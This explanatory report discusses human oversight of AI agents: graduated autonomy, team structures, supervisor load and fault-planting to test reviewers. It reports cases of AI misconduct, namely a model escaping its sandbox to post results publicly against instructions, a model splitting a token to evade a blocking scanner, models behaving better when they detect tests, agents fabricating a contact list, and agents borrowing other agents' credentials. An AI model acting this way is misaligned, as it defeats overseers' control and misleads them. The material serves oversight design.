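Limits should be tightened faster than they are loosened, because tightening them unnecessarily costs far less than failing to tighten them when needed. If the agent goes back to asking for approval without good reason, reviewing seven changes a day costs $14. If an update has raised its fault rate to 5% and nobody tightens the limit, the expected loss is $700 a day without a monitor and $119 with one that misses 17% of faults. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period before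 restoring autonomy, so that the agent doesn't keep switching between levels.

### Published schemes

Several recent proposals tie an agent's autonomy to its record. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), an agent installs small updates to third-party code by itself, but a person must approve its plan for any change to the login system. After a quarter without incident, the team gives the agent more freedom with updates. A company should count actions rather than months, because a quarter might include only 60 updates, and 60 without incident would still be consistent with a long-run rate of one bad update in 20.

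*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives exact conditions for promoting an agent. The agent earns autonomy separately for each skill, starting with observation and moving through drafts to independent work. To move up, its correction rate must be below a set threshold and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If an automated quality score is available, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, while demotion is automatic.

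A reviewer who stops reading also makes fewer corrections, which looks the same as the agent improving. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend that companies occasionally plant errors to check the reviewer. Their first condition has another flaw, which they don't discuss. It requires corrections to fall, so an agent that has never needed one can never qualify. A fixed limit on the fault rate would avoid this. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, tested their quality scoring on 40 to 60 prompts at a time with an AI judge, but did not test promotion.

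*Soei* (2026) proposes that a coding agent pass a fixed set of test tasks before it gets a higher level of autonomy in a class of work. If a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its threshold, the agent automatically loses that level.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents in use at a large cloud provider to repair network faults. The agents start as advisers and gain authority as they meet targets for success, unnecessary actions, reversals and human overrides. If they fail too often on one kind of fault, they lose authority for that kind only. Malik, who works in Microsoft's cloud networking division, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults alone, and that no unnecessary repair has affected customers.

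Malik doesn't report the number of repairs, so these results are hard to interpret. If there were no critical incidents in 300 repairs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, while none in 30,000 would lower that limit to 0.01%. Malik also doesn't compare gradual promotion with any other way of granting autonomy.

### Utah's trial with prescriptions

The published results of a public trial in Utah are more informative. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has assessed requests to renew prescriptions. Doctors review its recommendations in the first phase, and it is meant to renew some prescriptions on its own later.

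Reports differ on when doctors scale back their review of prescription renewals in Utah's AI pilot. According to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and then a random 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a review of the first 250 patients before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. In a single category, 250 clean renewals would suggest a fault rate below about 1.2%, but if the 250 patients are spread over the scheme's roughly 190 drugs, they average little more than one per drug.

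The system's record in the first five months was mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. So in about six of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription that a doctor was not yet ready to approve. Doctors also thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

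Before these results, Doctronic had said that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune. The two figures may measure agreement differently, and a request for more information doesn't prove that a renewal was dangerous. But the gap is a good reason to collect evidence in the setting where the agent will work.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has started an independent review. The trial was still in its first phase, so the results can't show what happens once doctors stop checking each renewal. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool after its approval without comparable scrutiny. A rule that resets autonomy after every significant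 change is meant to prevent that.

### Why a record can mislead

A new model can make an old record irrelevant even if the agent's tools and instructions stay the same. For example, during a test, the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and submitted its results to the public site.

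Earlier models had given up at that point. They had stayed inside the sandbox partly because they hadn't found a way out, so a company that relied on their clean record would have trusted the sandbox too much with the new model. A more capable version may therefore need tighter limits at first, even if it makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

If the agent starts again from zero, it needs 73 working days to make 510 clean changes, and a new version may arrive before it has finished. The engineer can shorten the process by replaying past changes on a copy of the database and comparing the new version's actions with the old version's. If the new version does well, it can have a shorter live trial. Replays shouldn't replace the live trial, because they cover only situations that have come up before. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a similar allowance for autonomy certificates, which an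 outside body would issue for a particular agent and environment. A change to either would require renewal, but renewal could be faster if the change was minor.

Changes outside the agent can also make a permission unsafe. If the shop adds a second currency, corrections that were safe for months could start producing wrong totals. No one could predict this from the agent's record. An expiry date on the permission would at least make someone review it.

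Averages hide rare, severe failures. Suppose an agent made no errors in 300 audited actions, but 299 of them corrected spelling in product descriptions and only one moved a table. That is good evidence that the agent corrects spelling reliably but almost none that it moves tables reliably, so the engineer should count the two separately.

A record can also reflect the weaknesses of the check that produced it. In another case at OpenAI, a scanner detected an access token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the long-running model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A log of the scanner's alerts would have looked clean from then on. A monitor that read the model's comments and reasoning could have caught the workaround, because the model had openly described it there.

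Some models behave better when they recognise a test, which is a different problem from working around a check, as that model did, and it weakens any record built on staged tests. Suppose an agent passes 300 staged tests without a fault but recognises nine out of ten of them. Only the 30 it didn't recognise count as evidence, so its fault rate in ordinary work could be as high as 10%. If it recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. The engineer should therefore base promotion mostly on ordinary work, chosen at random for audit after the agent has finished it.

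### The dispute over limits to delegation

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI also say models can do more than people ask of them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

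All three companies sell AI, and the evidence is about capability more than safety. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Failure in those tests had no real consequences. An agent that fails half the time may be useful in a discardable workspace, but that doesn't justify giving it access to the live database. Anthropic also warns against comparing METR's figure directly with the length of turns.

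*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that autonomy should keep growing with capability. The paper objects to a level of autonomy rather than a list of actions, and defines "fully autonomous" systems as those that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people have set. Such a system might create a process that gets around a safeguard, or combine steps that are harmless separately into something dangerous. The paper finds many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit from giving up human control completely. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

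A good record does little to counter this objection to full autonomy, because the agent earned that record within limits and the objection is to removing them. Supporters reply that full autonomy could offset human error or help solve problems such as climate change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for full autonomy in some cases, such as in a closed environment or for work that human intervention demonstrably makes worse.

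In practice, the two camps disagree less about an agent like the one in the example. It writes and runs code, but in a sandbox with fixed limits, so Mitchell and colleagues would call it semi-autonomous, and they accept semi-autonomous agents. Anthropic wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene, but objects to rules that would require people to approve every action. The two camps still disagree about whether enough evidence could ever justify removing the last human control.

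A permanent limit makes sense for rare and catastrophic actions, because nobody can collect enough evidence to justify lifting it. But reserving an action for a person doesn't make it safe. An engineer who has deleted 300 tables without a mistake, like an agent with the same record, has shown only that their error rate is probably below 1%, and they still need time to check each deletion.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough to make this practical. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public service for software developers were irreversible. At that rate, about three of the maintenance agent's 400 daily actions would be irreversible, and the engineer could spend ten minutes on each and still have half of the daily hour left.

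## Dividing oversight among people and teams

One engineer may need only an hour a day to oversee one maintenance agent. If other teams at the shop start using agents for invoicing, stock and customer service, the company has to decide who monitors each agent, who can stop it, and who is responsible for what it does.

### Five ways to divide the work

In the sample digest, the maintenance agent asked to change the format of the live orders table, calling it unused although 180 orders had arrived in it that day. How people discover the mistake, and who decides what to do, depends on how the company has organised its oversight.

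| Structure | From detection to decision | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The user is the only overseer | The engineer who set the task sees the request, recognises the table and refuses | One agent, doing work the user knows well and could repair alone |
| One person supervises several agents | The supervisor doesn't recognise the table, spends ten minutes checking it, finds the new orders and refuses | Several agents doing similar work |
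| Several teams share a review desk | The reviewer on duty sees that the request affects live data and passes it to the database's owner, who refuses | Risky requests that need specialist knowledge or the same rule for every team |
| An agent supervises other agents, with a person above it | The supervising agent counts the new orders and blocks the request; the person reads its report and corrects the task | More work than people could read |
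| An independent team audits the work | A week after an engineer approved the request, an auditor finds the false description, and a manager tightens the rule | Checking whether the other arrangements work |

The user knows the task best but also has the most reason to approve an agent's actions, because refusing delays their own work. Their approval may put other people's data at risk. If an approved change deletes orders, for example, the finance team has to explain the missing money, though nobody consulted it. Passi and Singh therefore want oversight to expand as agents gain access to shared data and systems. Individual users still need clear controls, but teams also need review practices and a way to escalate problems, and the organisation needs audits and lasting records.

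A dedicated supervisor learns to recognise recurring kinds of failure, but knows less about each task. A shared desk can send a difficult request to the right specialist, though the agent has to wait in a queue. Each reviewer may also assume that a colleague has looked into a request, so every request needs one named reviewer.

An agent can read far more than any of these people, but agents can also pass mistakes to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a case from an experiment called the AI Village. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event, and one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched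 for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, while people repeatedly told them there was no list. Finally a person stepped in and ended the search.

A supervising agent might read in a shared file that the orders table is unused and repeat this to the engineer. If the claim is false, telling the agents so may not help while it remains in the file. The engineer needs to know which agent wrote the claim and on what evidence, and must be able to correct the file.

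Agents can also get around their limits by asking one another for help. If the maintenance agent has no password for the live database, it may ask a supervising agent that has one. Reid and colleagues warn that the second agent may assume the request is authorised. The software should therefore check each sensitive action against what a person has authorised, whichever agent asks for it.

An audit team can notice a bad habit that everyone else has come to accept, such as approving any change to a table that an agent calls unused. It needs to draw its own sample from the logs, because the team being audited may leave out embarrassing examples. It also shouldn't report to someone whose deadline depends on the agent. Since audits come too late to prevent the first mistake, the shop might let engineers oversee their own agents' routine work, send changes to live data to a review desk, and have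 someone from another department audit both.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers first studied this question with robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can operate effectively. They estimated it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to work out what is wrong and give new instructions.

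**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

If an agent works for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is (25 + 5) ÷ 5, or six. The supervisor spends five minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first one just as it needs attention again.

This works only if the agents take turns perfectly. Six agents would need all 30 minutes of the supervisor's time every half hour, so any delay to one also delays the next. In a standard queueing model where both times vary randomly around the same averages, an agent waits an average of about seven minutes for the supervisor each time it needs help if there are six agents, and just over three minutes if there are four. If all six stop at once, for example because the server that supplies packages fails, the last one waits 25 minutes.

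Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

Waiting time here covers both the queue and the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help. Interaction time includes time spent recalling what the vehicle was doing. If a supervisor needs two minutes to recall each agent's task, so that each interaction takes seven minutes, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.6. If each problem also waits an average of five minutes, the fan-out falls to 3.1 (25 ÷ 12 + 1), about half the original estimate.

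In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones, and most of the waiting came from problems the operators hadn't noticed. Problems went unnoticed for an average of 264 seconds, while drones in the queue waited 35 seconds. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise (the fan-out) by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was still 36% when the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

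Supervision seemed to get worse when the software pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. The operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. This result is tentative because only three people used each version of the software, but an engineer could easily get absorbed in one agent's interesting problem in the same way.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve other people steered two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze to collect objects. They collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but no more with eight. With six or eight robots, they also left more of them behind when time ran out than with two or four. They did best with between four and six robots, but none of the four prediction methods that Crandall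 and Cummings tried, including the two formulas above, consistently predicted this.

The simple formula failed partly because people with few robots interfered more, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. This shortened the measured neglect time. A company that times an engineer with a single agent may likewise overestimate how much attention its agents need.

Unlike drones, most AI agents can wait for an answer without crashing, so a long queue of waiting agents wastes time but does little damage. The danger comes from agents that go wrong and keep working. The company should therefore start a supervisor with two or three agents, then add one at a time and check whether problems go unnoticed for longer. It should also leave supervisors some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70%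 of the time. If each agent needs five minutes of attention in every 30, four agents already keep a supervisor busy for 67% of the time.

### Overload that builds up unnoticed

A supervisor can become overloaded even when no backlog builds up. Suppose two reviewers at a shared desk each have six hours a day for reviews. With 120 requests a day, they can spend six minutes on each. As the company adds agents, requests rise to 360 a day and the reviewers cut their time to two minutes per request. They still clear the queue every evening, so a manager who looks only at the queue sees no problem.

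As agents produce more than people can examine, automation bias and approval fatigue set in, and reviewers' skills may fade. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can begin long before a serious failure gets through.

The framework recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. To see whether the load is too high, the company should track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they escalate or overrule requests, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch (covered in the next section). If the load passes the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

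Someone should choose among these responses in advance, because a reviewer with 40 requests waiting is under pressure to work faster and may not feel entitled to pause another team's agent. Software can enforce a daily limit by holding back new work from low-priority agents once each reviewer has received, say, 60 requests.

The number of agents can also grow without anyone deciding to add them. If a supervisor has three agents and each starts three more, the supervisor now has 12. Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many agents can run at once and giving each one a separate identity linked to a named owner. Without separate identities, an engineer who finds a strange change in the database may know only that "an agent" made it, using a password that five teams share.

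### What the role requires

Passi and Singh argue that appointing a responsible person achieves little unless the company also provides time, training, expertise and authority. Oversight should be a recognised part of the job, and the company should remove other work to make room for it. If the engineer's daily hour is added to a full workload, the engineer will probably cut it short in any week with a deadline.

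The company also has to specify what the overseer may do without asking a manager: stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, make it repeat a task, or reject a result before anyone uses it. An overseer who can only approve or complain about requests has little control. Reviewers at a shared desk may need authority over agents that belong to more senior colleagues.

Authority is of little use if people are penalized for using it. In the earlier example of the shrinking orders table, pausing was worthwhile even though about 95 in 100 pauses turned out to be unnecessary. A manager who treats those 95 as mistakes gives the engineer a reason not to pause the agent next time. The manager should ask whether the pause was reasonable given what the engineer knew at the time.

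Overseers need records, some of which may belong to the company that supplies the agent. Passi and Singh advise buyers to secure access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt a system. The supplier may have reasons to share less after a serious loss.

Expertise is harder to specify. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated how much the user in each session seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow.

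Users the model rated as novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions. For users rated intermediate or above, the rate was 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices also abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures compare sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated value.

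A user's profession made less difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. For requests that affect customers' orders, the shop may therefore do better with a reviewer who understands orders and refunds than with a skilled programmer who doesn't. The reviewer doesn't need to be a leading specialist, because most of the difference in success was between novices and intermediate users.

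However, the ratings may exaggerate how much expertise contributes. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly because the task was hard could make its user look like a novice. The study also measured whether users got what they wanted, not whether they stopped harmful actions, and someone who abandons a failing run may be overseeing it well. The results do support the claim that people who know a subject get an agent out of difficulty more often, which is part of an overseer's job.

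### Who takes the blame

Suppose the engineer has an hour to answer 100 approval prompts. One prompt shows a command to delete the orders table but doesn't indicate that the table is live. The engineer approves it after 36 seconds. The company's incident report lists the cause as human error because the log shows who clicked "approve".

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted in *This morning's Observer column*). The column applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

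The engineer in the example approved the deletion, but someone else decided to send 100 prompts, allowed an hour for them, and chose a screen that left out the crucial fact. If the company only disciplines the engineer, the next person will face the same prompts with the same information.

This doesn't excuse every overseer. If the prompt had shown 180 new orders and the engineer had had ten minutes to consider it, approving the deletion would have been careless. To tell the two cases apart, investigators should ask what the person could see, how long they had, and whether they had the power to refuse. Overseers should be held responsible only for what those conditions allowed them to do.

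Somebody still has to answer for the conditions. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as the owner of a system or of a particular safeguard. This helps most when several agents contribute to a loss through steps that each looked reasonable, and nobody can identify a single decisive mistake. At the shop, the manager who sets the number of requests per reviewer could answer for overload, and the person who designs the prompt for what it omits.

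### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

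These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An agent that ranks a shop's job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that maintains the shop's software probably would not.

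Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary, asks organisations to define when a person must approve an agent's action. It suggests requiring approval when the stakes are high, the effects are irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a limit. Changing the format of the orders table would qualify because it is high-stakes and irreversible. But a reviewer can satisfy the requirement by approving the request without reading it.

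In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them, so requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed that government agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that Articles 14 and 26 require more than a person's presence, since a company that gives a reviewer 36 seconds and no authority would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. They can also point out that a person may catch a failure that no designer foresaw, and that people treated unfairly by a system need a human to appeal to.

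These replies answer only part of Green's objection. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of harmful actions that reviewers must catch, and a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still be influenced by it. A company might therefore have trained reviewers, a stop button and complete records without knowing whether its reviewers stop one in ten harmful actions or nine in ten. It could apply Green's test voluntarily by measuring this rate before it lets an agent change the live database.

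## Keeping overseers alert and testing what they catch

A company that measures its reviewers' catch rate this month can't assume the rate will be the same next year. The engineer who oversees the maintenance agent writes less code than before and rarely repairs anything by hand. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents this way makes people worse at oversight.

### How supervising an agent may weaken the supervisor

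Bainbridge's irony of automation is that people get out of practice at handling the failures that most need them. Someone overseeing an AI agent similarly has fewer chances to look for evidence, question a result or solve a problem unaided.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline may reinforce itself. Developers train many models on human feedback and may treat approval as a sign of good work. A tired engineer will approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer trains the next model on such approvals, the model may learn to write more summaries like it, which encourage the engineer to check even less. This full cycle is still a hypothesis, though there is some evidence for individual steps, such as a finding that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily.

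Inattention and skill loss need different remedies. Inattention can set in within an hour and a break may cure it, but skills fade more slowly and rest doesn't restore them.

### The evidence for skill loss

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and some hospitals use AI to mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. According to the review, a seasonal effect, a different mix of patients or a longer trend could also explain the fall.

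A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped. That final rate was not significantly different from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

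The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. In both studies the doctors still did the examinations themselves, so they got more practice than an engineer who only supervises.

Evidence on agents is thinner and relies heavily on self-reports. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's study became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Dhanorkar and Passi say most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

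In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, so skill at the underlying task probably matters. But the study found no link between experience with AI agents and the share of defects that people fixed. This is only weak evidence against skill loss, because the study was small and did not follow anyone's skills over time.

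Studies of chatbots and AI advice are less directly relevant to overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it doesn't show whether those people would miss an agent's mistake. Spatola (2026) describes more relevant research of his own in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. People whose AI gave them direct answers came to rely on it more, and this reliance later made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes or error rates.

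### Remedies for tired or unpractised overseers

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies but do not test them. The table shows how six of them might work at the shop.

| Remedy | Example at the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pause | The engineer writes down what a change will affect before reading the agent's explanation | Experiments on AI advice suggest that pauses reduce over-reliance |
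| Help in regaining situation awareness | The engineer sees all the changes from one stage of the work together, beside the plan | In one study, a new display made error-finding faster but hardly changed accuracy |
| Regular unaided work | The engineer replaces one library a month by hand | Studies disagree on whether skills fade, and don't test this remedy |
| Breaks and rotation | After 25 reviews, the engineer moves to other work | Laboratory research on vigilance, and common practice at airports |
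| Fatigue monitoring | Software tracks how long reviews take and how often the engineer asks for more evidence | Time spent is somewhat informative; pulse and gaze were not reliable |
| Role separation | Someone whose deadline doesn't depend on a change decides whether to approve it | An argument about incentives, not a trial |

A deliberate pause works best before the engineer has seen the agent's view. An engineer who first reads the agent's claim that "this table is unused" is more likely to agree with it, an effect known as anchoring. The pause should also require some thought, because an engineer can sit through a ten-second delay without considering the request. For example, the prompt might ask what assumption the approval depends on.

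Unaided work should cover the skills the engineer will need when the agent fails. Restoring a lost table on a copy of the database is better practice than fixing spelling in product descriptions. Rotating the engineer between work with the agent and work without it can provide some of this practice. Rotation should happen between tasks, because an overseer who takes over halfway through one lacks the situation awareness the previous overseer had built up.

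Monitoring overseers for fatigue is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in checking time. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A program that treated frequent typing as a sign of effort would therefore wrongly rate the failed attempts as more diligent. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish success from failure, and gaze patterns were inconsistent.

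Asking people how carefully they checked may work better. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the defect. These ratings are useful only while they have no consequences for the reviewer. An engineer who could lose a bonus for careless reviews will claim to have been thorough. Approval times can be gamed too, since an engineer who knows that software flags quick approvals can wait 30 seconds before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a manager could reuse the data to judge performance.

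To separate roles, the company could have two engineers who supervise different agents approve each other's changes to live data. Each would know less about the other's task and need longer to check it. They might also go easy on each other, hoping for the same in return, so the company would still have to measure what they catch.

### Would people adapt, or avoid the friction?

Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems without the pauses that reduce over-reliance, and users can often switch such checks off. Suppose a pause raises an engineer's catch rate from 40% to 60%. If the engineer then bypasses review for a third of actions, the overall rate falls back to 40%. The company should therefore reserve pauses for the few actions that could do serious harm, and track how often people bypass them.

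Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents' abilities are changing too fast for people to keep up. However, in *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three programs had done. They may have learned to check better or just grown suspicious. But overseers in ordinary work seldom find out what they missed, so they are unlikely to adapt in this way unless the company gives them that feedback.

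Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs help, but caution that they don't make a reviewer less tired or remove a reason to approve. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better display raised confidence but not accuracy, which supports this caution.

The broadest objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that they won't need watching. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of inattentive users could make agents worse. A company also needs someone competent to check an agent before deciding that it no longer needs oversight.

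### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose two engineers each review 1,000 requests and approve 980, an approval rate of 98%. The first engineer's agent made 20 harmful requests, and the engineer refused all of them. The second engineer's agent made 100 harmful requests, and the engineer approved 90 of them and refused ten, along with ten harmless requests. The approval rate doesn't show this difference. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because the agent could be making fewer harmful requests or the engineer could be missing more of them.

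The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has treated routine agreement with an AI system as a warning sign. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated, according to the summary of the ICO's view in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). That rule concerns decisions about people, such as loan applications, but the reasoning applies equally to approving an agent's requests.

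Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, that discussed what to measure instead. Participants defined oversight as monitoring and intervening in order to reduce risk. To do it effectively, an overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. The seminar proposed measures at four levels:

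- **The organisation:** records, costs and overall success.
- **The overseer:** knowledge, motivation, efficiency and mental load.
- **The AI system:** how well it performs with and without oversight.
- **The support tools:** how well they reveal problems.

For interventions, the seminar report suggests measuring how long it takes to resolve a problem and whether people followed the agreed procedure. It gives no target values and says that deciding how much oversight is enough requires a value judgement.

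Comparing results with and without oversight is the most informative of these measures because it includes both the harm a reviewer prevents and the good work they spoil. The shop could run the same jobs twice on a copy of its database, with the engineer reviewing only one of the runs. But real harmful actions may be too rare to measure this way, so the shop also has to plant some for the engineer to catch.

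### Planting faults in the reviewer's queue

For years, airports have tested security officers with software that inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. Many countries require this testing, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too much.

The shop can adapt the method for the maintenance agent:

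1. **Write realistic faults.** Examples include a deletion described as tidying, a package whose name imitates a trusted one, and an email with customers' addresses attached. A second engineer confirms that a careful reviewer could recognise each fault from the information available.
2. **Make them harmless.** The software changes only the text of a request, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, and discards the request whatever the engineer decides.
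3. **Announce the tests but not their timing.** The software plants faults at random moments, including late in the day.
4. **Record three results.** These are the share of planted faults the engineer catches, the share of harmless requests the engineer refuses, and the time each decision takes.
5. **Reveal each test immediately.** The engineer learns what the fault was and which sign gave it away.
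6. **Decide in advance what results will lead to a change.** The company writes down the lowest acceptable catch rate before testing begins.

For automated decisions about people, the ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, similarly suggests logging reviewers' decisions, testing the process on samples and running "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information.

### What 20 tests can show

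If the engineer catches 6 of 20 planted faults, or 30%, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so the engineer may catch anywhere from one in seven harmful actions to one in two.

In the earlier example of a change to a live record, review was worthwhile if the engineer caught more than 10% of harmful changes. The whole interval is above 10%, so review is still worthwhile. But it is also far below 80%, so the company can no longer assume that its reviews are careful. Both conclusions depend on the planted faults being about as hard to spot as real ones.

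Twenty tests are too few to show whether a change has helped. If the engineer catches 10 of the next 20 after the company revises the prompt, the rate has risen from 30% to 50%. But a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time even if the new prompt made no difference. The company needs about 93 planted faults with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size.

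Comparing individual reviewers takes many tests too. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth. That is adequate for a first indication, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the officer.

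The table applies their formula for longer and shorter tests. It assumes that engineers differ from one another as much as airport officers do.

| Planted faults per reviewer | 95% interval if the reviewer catches 30% | Reliability for comparing reviewers | Time at one fault a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 0.32 | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 0.70 | 20 weeks |
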